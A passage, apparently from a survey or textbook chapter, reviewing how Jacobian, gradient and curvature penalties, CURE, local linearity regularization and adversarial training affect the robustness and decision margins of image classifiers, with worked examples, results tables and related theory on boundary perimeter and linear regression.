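The Jacobian penalty acts only on the denominator of the lower bound. As in the earlier linear example, halving all the logits cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves every label and margin unchanged.

The classification loss resists this only to a limited extent. Take a two-class network with logits st/2 and −st/2, where t is the signed distance to the boundary, and suppose that every training input is on the correct side at distance 1. The squared Frobenius norm is s²/2, so training minimizes

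log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + λs²/2

The minimum is where λs = 1/(1 + eˢ). At λ = 0.0013, this gives s = 5 and a predicted probability of 99.3% for the true class. At λ = 0.06 it gives s = 2 and 88%, and at λ = 0.27 it gives s = 1 and 73%. As λ rises from 0.0013 to 0.27, the penalty term ‖J‖_F² falls from 12.5 to 0.5, while the margin stays at 1.

The penalty can still widen margins if the data allow a boundary farther from the inputs. Suppose such a boundary would put the same inputs at distance 2. The network could then keep its logit gaps, and so its loss, with half the slope and a quarter of the penalty. Training can therefore lower the penalty in two ways. Distinguishing them requires comparing the Jacobian norm with the logit gaps or measuring the distance to the boundary with an attack, since the norm alone is not enough.

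In a linear model, the logits are Wx + b, so the Jacobian is the weight matrix W at every input and the Jacobian penalty is the sum of the squared weights. This is the L2 (ridge) penalty, so the previous section's points about the direction of the weight vector apply unchanged. The gradient penalty does not reduce to the L2 penalty. In a two-class linear model it is q²‖w‖², where q is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class and w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so it is largest on inputs that the model misclassifies.

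### Estimating the Jacobian norm

Computing ‖J‖_F² exactly requires one backward pass through the network for each of its C rows. This is affordable for ten classes but not for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues use random projections instead, which *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* had already tried without loss of accuracy. For each training input, the procedure is:

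1. Draw C independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by their joint length. The result is a random unit vector v with one entry per class.
2. Multiply v by the logits to get a single number, v·z.
3. Backpropagate from v·z to the input. This gives the vector vJ, a random mixture of the rows of J.
4. Take C‖vJ‖² as the estimate of ‖J‖_F².
5. Average the estimates over the batch, and over several draws of v if desired. Then differentiate the average with respect to the weights, as with any other part of the loss.

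The factor C is needed because each coordinate of a random unit vector has an average square of 1/C, while the cross-terms between coordinates average to zero. If J has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), the true value is 9 + 16 = 25. The estimate is 2 × 9 = 18 for v = (1, 0) and 2 × 16 = 32 for v = (0, 1). All estimates lie between 18 and 32, and their average over all directions is 25. One equation in Hoffman and colleagues' paper omits the factor C, although their algorithm includes it. Using that equation would in effect divide λ by C.

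A single estimate can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues prove that its variance, divided by the square of the true value, is at most

2(C − 1)/(C + 2)

For ten classes this is 1.5, so the typical error can be as large as 122% of the true value. This worst case occurs when J has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. If the rows are perpendicular and equally long, the estimate is exact for any v. Averaging over a batch of 100 inputs reduces the error about tenfold, to roughly 12%, if the inputs' errors are independent and their Jacobian norms are similar. On MNIST with batches of that size, a single projection gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty.

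The computation the penalty adds hardly depends on the number of classes. With the penalty, training took about 1.3 times as long for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for ResNet-18, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10.

The random vector can also be on the input side. Walker and colleagues draw a vector u with one normally distributed entry per input value and compute Ju, the rate at which the logits change as the input x moves along u. The average of ‖Ju‖² is again ‖J‖_F², with no extra factor, and computing Ju takes only a forward pass. Because u lies in the same space as x, they can choose it perpendicular to x. The penalty then ignores sensitivity along x, which suits their theory, in which the best classifier's Jacobian is aligned with x.

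### Decision cells with and without the penalty

Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the penalty's effect by drawing slices through the input space of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. They choose a random plane through a test image and colour each point by the class the network predicts. Connected regions of one colour are cross-sections of the network's decision cells, and a circle marks the distance from the image to the closest boundary in the plane. Without regularization, the cells are ragged. L2 weight decay makes their edges smoother but does not reliably make them larger. With the Jacobian penalty, the boundaries lie visibly farther from the image.

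But a random plane can be misleading because it rarely contains the shortest route to the boundary. For a flat boundary in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, the closest point in a random plane is typically about 20 times as far away as the closest point overall. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also drew planes through two adversarial images, one made against a network without the penalty and one against a network with it. The first image did not fool the network with the penalty. This is limited evidence of robustness, since an attacker who knows that network would make images against it instead.

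They also measured clean accuracy and the Jacobian norm ‖J‖_F on test images, with a different small network for each data set:

| Regularizer | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ‖J‖_F | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ‖J‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| L2 weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
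| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also the largest Jacobian. The Jacobian penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but did not lower it on MNIST. Hoffman and colleagues had chosen its strength, λ = 0.01, on MNIST and reused it on CIFAR-10 without tuning.

They take the smaller norm on MNIST as a sign that the margins have grown, but the norm alone doesn't show this, because smaller logits would also reduce it. Weight decay, for example, cut the MNIST norm sevenfold, yet the slices show no consistent growth in the cells.

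Attacks give better evidence. Hoffman and colleagues plot accuracy against the L2 distance needed to fool each network, using the Carlini–Wagner attack among others. They do not tabulate the distances, but they say the penalty can typically double them without much loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm by a factor of 30 compared with no regularization. The two comparisons have different baselines, because the attacked networks also had weight decay and usually dropout. Still, the gap between a factor of 2 and a factor of 30 suggests that much of the reduction in the norm came from smaller logits.

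On MNIST, networks trained with the penalty also did better under attack than adversarially trained ones, but the adversarial training was mild. It used the gradient sign method with steps of at most 0.01, while the projected gradient attack in the tests could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed to fool ResNet-18 on some images at any distance tried. Hoffman and colleagues had not tuned the attack carefully, so the distances for that network may be too high. In an early test on ImageNet, with a single run at each strength, the penalty also increased resistance to attacks but gave no visible gain against random noise.

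### Matching the penalty to the attack

Penalizing the squared L2 norm of the input gradient suits attacks limited in L2 norm because, to first order, a perturbation with L2 norm at most ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖∇loss‖₂. If the perturbation's L-infinity norm is at most ε instead, the first-order limit is ε‖∇loss‖₁, by the dual-norm rule of the previous section.

The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. Two gradients on a CIFAR-10 image can both have an L2 norm of 1 even if one is concentrated in a single value and the other is spread evenly over all 3,072. An L2 penalty is the same for both, but their L1 norms are 1 and √3072 ≈ 55, so an L-infinity attacker gains 55 times as much from the second.

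To make input-gradient penalties fast enough for large networks, Finlay and Oberman (2019) replaced exact second derivatives with a finite-difference scheme. For the L1 norm, for example, the scheme moves every input value by a small step h in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The resulting rise in the loss, divided by h, is approximately ‖∇loss‖₁, and training can differentiate this quotient with ordinary backpropagation.

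Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalize the Jacobian's two-to-infinity norm, which is the L2 length of its longest row. They arrange the Jacobian with one row per input value, so the longest row belongs to the input value that affects the logits most. If that row has length R, a perturbation r changes the logits by at most R Σ|rᵢ|. By the matching rule, this penalty fits an attacker with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, such as one who makes large changes to a few pixels.

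To estimate R without computing the whole matrix A, the algorithm draws random vectors X of +1s and −1s and multiplies each entry of X by the corresponding entry of AAᵀX. On average, the cross-terms cancel and leave the squared length of each row of A. The algorithm then picks the row with the largest estimate and computes its length exactly. The earlier iterative method could settle on the wrong row. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, that method returns 1 with a probability of about 0.295.

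The new penalty outperformed its rivals on WideResNet-16-10, a wide convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 14.5%, compared with 13.3% for the Frobenius penalty and 11.7% with no penalty. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 23.4%, 20.7% and 20.2%. But projected gradient descent ran for only two steps, and the only other attack was the single-step gradient sign method. Tests with such weak attacks cannot show whether the penalty widened the margin or only masked the gradient. The penalty is also matched to attacks that limit the sum of the changes to the input, whereas the gradient sign method limits the largest change to any one value.

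### Penalizing each layer separately

Another approach is to penalize the Jacobian of each layer instead of the whole network's. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, uses the penalty

(1/L) Σ over layers Σ_i φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖²

where L is the number of layers, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, z_i is here the input to unit i's activation function, and W_i is the row of weights feeding that unit. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of one layer's Jacobian. A single forward pass supplies every quantity in it.

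A network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so making every layer less sensitive limits the sensitivity of the whole network. Like limiting the product of spectral norms, this is stricter than necessary. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed a layer-wise penalty as a substitute for penalizing the full Jacobian, because it takes less compute. Hoffman and colleagues say later studies found that this penalty reduced clean accuracy and improved robustness only slightly.

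Martnishn compared DREG with four other regularizers and with no regularization in 960 training runs of small fully connected networks on image, text, tabular and heart-signal data. Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG and 76.27% without regularization. On the data sets that Martnishn classes as messy, including MNIST with 40% wrong training labels and heart signals with added noise, it was 75.19% with DREG and 74.42% without regularization. DREG's overall lead over dropout was not statistically significant. The study included no adversarial attacks, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to them, so DREG's effect on the margin is still unknown.

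### The gradient penalty on ImageNet

Most work on gradient penalties before 2024 used small data sets or found the penalty much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a far better result on ImageNet with an L1 penalty matched to L-infinity attacks. Their network was a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, and they started from weights already trained on ImageNet. They then minimized

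0.8 × loss + 1.2 × (ε/σ) ‖∇loss‖₁

with ε = 4/255, the budget of the attack they wanted to withstand. The network receives pixel values divided by a standard deviation of σ = 0.225, so a change of ε in a pixel is a change of ε/σ in what the network sees. The term (ε/σ)‖∇loss‖₁ is therefore the first-order estimate of how much the attack could raise the loss.

The adversarially trained network in the comparison had the same architecture and starting point. Its training used three steps of projected gradient descent and the recipe behind the best ImageNet result at the time. The accuracies below are on clean images and under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

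| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Without training on any perturbed images, the penalized network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy at the largest of these budgets, in 63% of the computing time. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight to 0.6 brought adversarial accuracy to 52.5% and reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a budget of 8/255, the penalized network had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for the adversarially trained network.

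Since a gradient penalty can cause gradient masking, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks for it. Doubling the iterations of most of AutoAttack's components raised its success rate by only 0.02%. The penalized network's accuracy was 54% on perturbations made against it and 63.6% on perturbations made against the adversarially trained network. If its gradients were masked, one would expect the transferred perturbations to be more effective. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. These checks make masking an unlikely explanation for most of the gain in robustness.

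The choice of activation function explains part of the difference from earlier work. A ResNet-50 with ReLU activations trained with the penalty reached only 16.9% clean accuracy and 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with GeLUs, a smooth function of similar shape, the same penalty gave 60.3% and 30.0%. With adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy was similar for ReLU (31.6%) and GeLU (32.6%).

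A single unit shows why ReLU is a problem. The output ReLU(wx + b) has slope w with respect to x when wx + b is positive and slope 0 otherwise. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove its slope. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on both sides of the switch, so gradient descent gets no signal that lowering b would help. In a smooth unit, the slope changes gradually with b, so gradient descent does get that signal.

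Besides a smooth activation, training needed an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a very low learning rate at the start. Hoffman and colleagues had used the smooth tanh activation on MNIST but ReLU on CIFAR-10, where their penalty still reduced the Jacobian norm. The penalty lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so it was probably much weaker than the ImageNet one.

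Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin Transformer to align the input gradients of its logits with the edges in the image, without penalizing the size of those gradients. The network's accuracy was 76.8% on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between the gradients and the edges, which does not change when the network rescales its logits. The network therefore cannot lower this penalty by shrinking its logits, so the gain in robustness must have another source.

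The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the two robust networks differ between a clean image and the decision boundary. At clean images, they had nearly the same average gradient norm and curvature. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved the images step by step in the direction of an attack, both quantities rose faster in the network with the gradient penalty. They suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean images, the only points where training had kept its gradient small.

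## Adversarial training and penalties on curvature

A network with small gradients at its clean training images can still be steep a short distance away from them. Adversarial training addresses this by computing the loss at perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues state it as two nested problems:

min over weights of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ within the budget ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed input.

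This objective depends on the margin more directly than a gradient or Jacobian penalty does. In a two-class network, both classes have probability ½ at the decision boundary, so the loss there is log 2, or about 0.69. If the boundary passes within ε of x, the inner maximum is at least 0.69, however small the logits and gradients at x are, so an inner maximum below 0.69 means the margin exceeds ε.

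For a deep network, however, computing the inner maximum exactly takes too much computation. Training usually approximates it with several steps of projected gradient descent. Each step needs another backward pass, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The attack gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, so the training loss can be low because the attack failed rather than because the margin is wide.

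### Expanding the inner maximum

For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately linear:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ·∇loss(x)

The largest value of the right-hand side over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is

loss(x) + ε‖∇loss(x)‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with an input-gradient penalty of strength λ = ε. For an L-infinity budget this is the L1 penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on ImageNet, with slightly different weights, and the maximizing perturbation is that of the fast gradient sign method.

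For example, suppose a logistic regression model with weights w = (2, −1, 1) gives an input from the positive class a score of 2. The loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127, and the wrong class has probability q ≈ 0.119. The input gradient is −qw ≈ (−0.238, 0.119, −0.119), with an L1 norm of 0.477. At ε = 0.1 the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and the first-order estimate of the loss is 0.127 + 0.1 × 0.477 ≈ 0.175. The perturbation lowers the score from 2 to 1.6, so the exact loss is log(1 + e⁻¹·⁶) ≈ 0.184.

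The estimate gets worse as the budget grows:

| ε | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.575 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.604 | 1.444 | 2.127 |

At ε = 0.5 the attacker can just reach the decision boundary, but the first-order estimate is only about half the true loss. The second-order estimate adds ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This term grows with the square of ε, so it matters little when the budget is small but can dominate when it is large. The score in this example is linear, so all the curvature comes from the cross-entropy loss, whereas in a deep network the logits curve as well.

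Deep networks can also learn to exploit the approximation. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x)|

They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of projected gradient descent. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Clean accuracy was about 84%, but accuracy under their strongest attack, which tries every wrong class as a target, was 0%. With four steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and adversarial accuracy rose to 45.9%. Using sixteen steps instead of four raised adversarial accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

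An attack with one or two steps searches only a small part of the set of allowed perturbations, so a network can have low loss at the points the attack reaches and much higher loss elsewhere in the set. Training then produces gradient masking instead of wider margins.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues studied how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and trained them for another 10 to 20 epochs on images perturbed with DeepFool. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the perturbed images from the other effects of training from scratch.

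Their measure of curvature was the set of eigenvalues of H, which give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. For a CIFAR-10 image H has 3,072 rows and columns, so they avoided computing it in full. Multiplying H by a vector z needs only two gradients:

Hz ≈ [∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)] / h

They deliberately kept the step h finite. In a network with ReLU activations, the exact second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere, because the logits bend only at the joins between linear pieces. Even for a smooth function, derivatives at a single point can be misleading. The tanh(5x) score in the first section has its boundary at distance 1, but adding the second-order term only reduces the estimated distance from about 1,100 to about 15.

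The eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, shrank strongly after adversarial fine-tuning. Only a few were large in both the original and the fine-tuned networks. In cross-sections of input space, the boundaries were also flatter and farther from the image after fine-tuning. The cross-sections are weaker evidence than the eigenvalues because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that the boundary near a single image can look strongly curved in one plane and flat in another.

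If the loss is nearly linear, a simple attack should do almost as well as an elaborate one. Adversarial accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255 fit this prediction:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (L-infinity) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Using twenty steps instead of one lowered the original network's accuracy by almost 38 points and the fine-tuned network's by about 4.

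### How curvature limits the margin

To connect curvature with the margin, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the loss near an input x by its quadratic approximation. Consider a two-class problem in which the network misclassifies an input once its loss exceeds a threshold t, such as log 2. Let c = t − loss(x) be the rise in loss that the attacker needs, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and u the unit vector in the direction of that eigenvalue. If ν is positive, the shortest L2 perturbation r that reaches the threshold satisfies

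(√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖) / ν ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (√((g·u)² + 2νc) − |g·u|) / ν

The lower bound holds because a perturbation of length a can raise the quadratic loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa². Setting this equal to c and solving for a gives the bound. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u or −u, whichever raises the loss more, and the loss increases by |g·u|a + ½νa².

Both bounds fall as ν rises. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 0.5, the boundary is at distance 0.5 if the loss is linear. If the gradient points along u, the two bounds coincide, and the distance is 0.33 for ν = 3, 0.25 for ν = 8 and 0.17 for ν = 24. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. For two random directions, it would be about 0.02. At ν = 8, a cosine of 0.43 gives a distance between 0.25 and 0.30, so the bounds are fairly tight.

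The upper bound also shows why a small gradient alone gives little protection. If the gradient at x were zero, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, c/‖g‖, would be infinite, but the boundary in the quadratic model would be at most √(2c/ν) away, which is 0.35 in the example with ν = 8.

Despite the apparent conflict, these results are compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the two claims concern different comparisons. The margin formula for linear classifiers shows that a linear model is vulnerable if its slope is steep relative to its score. For a given slope and loss, upward curvature brings the boundary closer than it would be without curvature.

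### Penalizing curvature directly

Lower curvature might be only a side effect of adversarial training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty, CURE (curvature regularization), that lowers curvature without training on the loss at perturbed images. A natural choice would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over normally distributed random vectors z. Estimating it well would take many random directions, most of which would miss the few that matter. CURE therefore uses a single direction in which the loss is likely to curve strongly, that of the gradient's signs. For each training image, it works as follows:

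1. Compute the input gradient ∇loss(x).
2. Take the sign of each entry and divide by the L2 length of the result. This gives the unit vector z.
3. Compute the input gradient again at x + hz.
4. Add λ‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖² to the ordinary loss.
5. Update the weights to lower the total.

They fine-tuned already trained networks for 20 epochs, with λ = 4 for ResNet-18 and λ = 8 for a WideResNet. The step h rose from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed there. The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, on which a step of 1.5 would change each value by only 0.03. A scale from 0 to 1 seems more likely, because the change would then be about 7/255, close to the attack's budget of 8/255.

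The penalty takes two backward passes, whereas a strong attack takes about ten. On CIFAR-10, under projected gradient descent with 20 steps and ε = 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
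| WideResNet, adversarial | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN at ε = 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% adversarial accuracy, compared with 0.9% for ordinary training and a previously published 33% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet's adversarial accuracy barely changed under a 100-step attack (41.1%), and an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs left accuracy higher (44.5%). Both results are evidence against gradient masking, although later work used stronger attacks on CURE.

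CURE shows that penalizing changes in the gradient can produce most of the robustness of adversarial training. It does not isolate curvature as the cause, because shrinking all the network's gradients also lowers the penalty and can widen the margin. The remaining gap of 4 to 7 points may come from higher-order terms that a quadratic approximation leaves out, or from a poor choice of λ and h, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest.

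### Penalizing departures from linearity

CURE compares gradients at two points along one direction. Qin and colleagues instead search the whole budget for the point where the linear approximation is worst. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) follows from a bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget:

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ·∇loss(x)| + γ(ε, x)

If both terms on the right are small, no attack within the budget can raise the loss much. Training therefore minimizes

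loss(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇loss(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation fails most. A few gradient steps are enough to find a usable δ*.

With μ = 0 the penalty has no explicit gradient term, but it still discourages steep logits. The cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the logits, so it cannot be both steep and linear over a long distance. In the logistic regression example, γ is 0.33 at ε = 0.5 even though the score is linear in the input. Qin and colleagues prove that, up to the error of a quadratic approximation, |δ·∇loss| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the true class. Adding the gradient term still helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

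The penalty also works with few steps, where adversarial training fails. With two steps and μ = 0, LLR reached 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, while adversarial training with two steps reached 0%. LLR searches for the point where the loss departs most from linearity, which exposes the kind of jagged loss surface that makes weak attacks miss adversarial perturbations.

For a fair comparison, Qin and colleagues trained all the methods themselves on one architecture, WideResNet-28-8, with a smooth activation function. The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

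| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training ranked first under the weak and strong attacks, but LLR ranked first under the strongest. From the weakest attack to the strongest, adversarial training lost 8 points, while the two penalties lost about 3 each. Qin and colleagues take the larger loss as a sign that standard adversarial training itself causes some gradient masking.

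On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, LLR with two attack steps per update reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training with 30 steps reached 69.2% and 39.7%. On 128 TPU cores, LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36. These accuracies come from only 1,000 test images, but the 7.3-point gap in adversarial accuracy is too large to be sampling noise. At ε = 16/255, both methods had about 6% adversarial accuracy, and LLR had lower clean accuracy (51.2% against 64.1%).

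The result at 4/255 was the best published at the time. The adversarially trained Swin Transformer described in the previous section later did better at the same budget, though against a different set of attacks.

### The adversary as a penalty on the perimeter

CURE and LLR penalize the curvature of the loss, which is distinct from the curvature of the decision boundary. Logistic regression, for example, has a flat boundary and a curved loss. Separate mathematical work studies the boundary itself. It treats a two-class classifier as a region A of input space, with label 1 inside and label 0 outside, and counts errors instead of using a smooth loss.

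An attacker with budget ε causes an error on every input that the classifier already gets wrong, and also on every correctly classified input that lies within ε of the boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write this as

adversarial error = ordinary error + ε × Per_ε(A)

where Per_ε(A) is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. These inputs fill a strip on each side of the boundary, label 1 inside A and label 0 outside. The share of inputs in a thin strip is roughly its width times its length times the density of the data, so dividing by the width leaves a length weighted by density. This makes Per_ε(A) a kind of perimeter. The identity is exact for every ε and every way of measuring distance.

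Suppose the inputs lie evenly over a unit square and both labels are equally common near the boundary. With a straight boundary of length 1, attacks of size ε then raise the error rate by about ε, which is 1 percentage point at ε = 0.01. With a winding boundary of length 1.5, they raise it by about 1.5 points, provided the bends are much wider than ε. If straightening the boundary adds less than half a point of ordinary error, the straight boundary has the lower error rate under attack.

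García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, had earlier worked out how the best boundary moves as ε grows from zero. It starts at the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its likelier label. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the densities of inputs with labels 0 and 1, ρ their sum, n the unit vector pointing out of A at right angles to the boundary, and κᵢ the boundary's curvatures, positive where A bulges outwards. At ε = 0, the boundary's outward speed per unit of ε is

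v = −(∇ρ·n + ρ Σκᵢ) / (∇ρ₀·n − ∇ρ₁·n)

The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign, but its optimality condition and worked examples give the version above. The first term in the numerator moves the boundary towards regions with fewer inputs. The second pulls in bulges and fills in hollows, as in mean curvature flow, which shrinks a curve's length or a surface's area as fast as possible. The denominator is large where one label changes sharply to the other, so the boundary moves slowly there.

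In a two-dimensional plot of the decision regions, thin protrusions of one class would retract as ε grew, narrow gaps would fill in, and small isolated regions would shrink and disappear. The boundary would become shorter and smoother and move towards areas with few data points.

García Trillos and Murray illustrate the curvature term with inputs spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. The probability of label 1 falls steadily from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge, so the Bayes boundary is a circle of radius 0.5. In two dimensions, their condition for the best circle gives a radius of

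r = (1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²)) / 4

which is 0.44 at ε = 0.05 and 0.38 at ε = 0.08. The circle shrinks because moving it is cheap. Near the boundary the labels are almost a coin toss, so moving the circle inwards by s adds only about s² to the ordinary error. The move also shortens the boundary and saves about 2εs in errors under attack. The best trade-off for small ε is therefore s = ε.

The island disappears abruptly at ε ≈ 0.089, while its radius is still 0.35. Above this value, labelling every input 0 gives fewer errors under attack than any circle does. García Trillos and Murray prove guarantees only for small ε and expect such jumps at larger values. They prove that their equations track the best classifier up to some positive ε in one dimension, but in higher dimensions they must also assume that a smooth solution exists.

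Two later papers extended the theory. According to *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022), adversarial training with a vanishing budget selects, among the classifiers with the lowest possible ordinary error, those with the smallest weighted perimeter. In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) proved that the boundary's motion converges to a weighted mean curvature flow beyond its first movement. Their proof applies to a modified procedure that retrains repeatedly and weights each input by its distance from the previous boundary. Without these weights, the boundary would not move from its starting position if it was smooth and ε was small. The theorem supports the view that adversarial training shortens the boundary, but it does not establish this for the standard procedure.

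Applying the theory to trained networks requires more caution because a training set is finite. If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, any boundary that stays at least ε away from every training point has zero adversarial training error, however much it winds elsewhere. The perimeter penalty is zero for all these boundaries, so it does not favour the smooth ones. Bungert and colleagues prove that for L2 budgets a solution with a smooth boundary always exists, but training may find a different one.

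### Is adversarial training only regularization?

Any worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus the increase that the attack causes, so one can always describe adversarial training as regularization with that increase as the penalty. This description is more informative if the penalty has a formula that doesn't require finding the worst-case perturbation.

Linear regression, which predicts a number y as x·w, has such a formula. A perturbation of size ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖w‖_*, and the worst one shifts it away from y. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from the resulting worst-case loss:

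(|y − x·w| + ε‖w‖_*)² = (y − x·w)² + 2ε|y − x·w| ‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*²

This differs from a standard weight penalty because the middle term multiplies the norm by the prediction error. The term is therefore larger for inputs that the model fits badly and zero for inputs that it fits exactly.

A single training point with y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1 shows the consequence for L2 perturbations. The best w is a multiple of x, say w = ax. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖² to the squared error, gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so any positive λ shrinks the weights. Adversarial training minimizes (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². The minimum is at a = 1, an exact fit with no shrinkage, when ε is below 1, and at a = 0 when ε is above 1.

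Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for models with more weights than training points, if the training inputs are linearly independent. Up to a threshold in ε, adversarial training gives the solution with the smallest ‖w‖_* among those that fit the data exactly. Above the threshold, this solution is no longer optimal. Ridge regression approaches the corresponding solution only as λ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, the adversarially trained model's training error dropped suddenly at the predicted threshold, while ridge regression's fell gradually.

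For larger ε, adversarial training with an L-infinity budget can have the same solution as the lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. This happens for some value of λ when the outputs are positive, the inputs average to zero, and the weights are small enough. Under the same conditions, adversarial training with an L2 budget matches ridge regression for some λ. No simple formula converts ε into λ. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients, the lasso and L-infinity adversarial training gave almost indistinguishable solutions over the range of strengths.

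The equivalence is exact without these conditions if the attacker divides one budget among all the training inputs. If the root-mean-square size of the perturbations is at most ε, the worst-case root-mean-square error is the ordinary root-mean-square error plus a fixed penalty, ε‖w‖_*. Xu and colleagues' theorem for support vector machines also relies on a shared budget.

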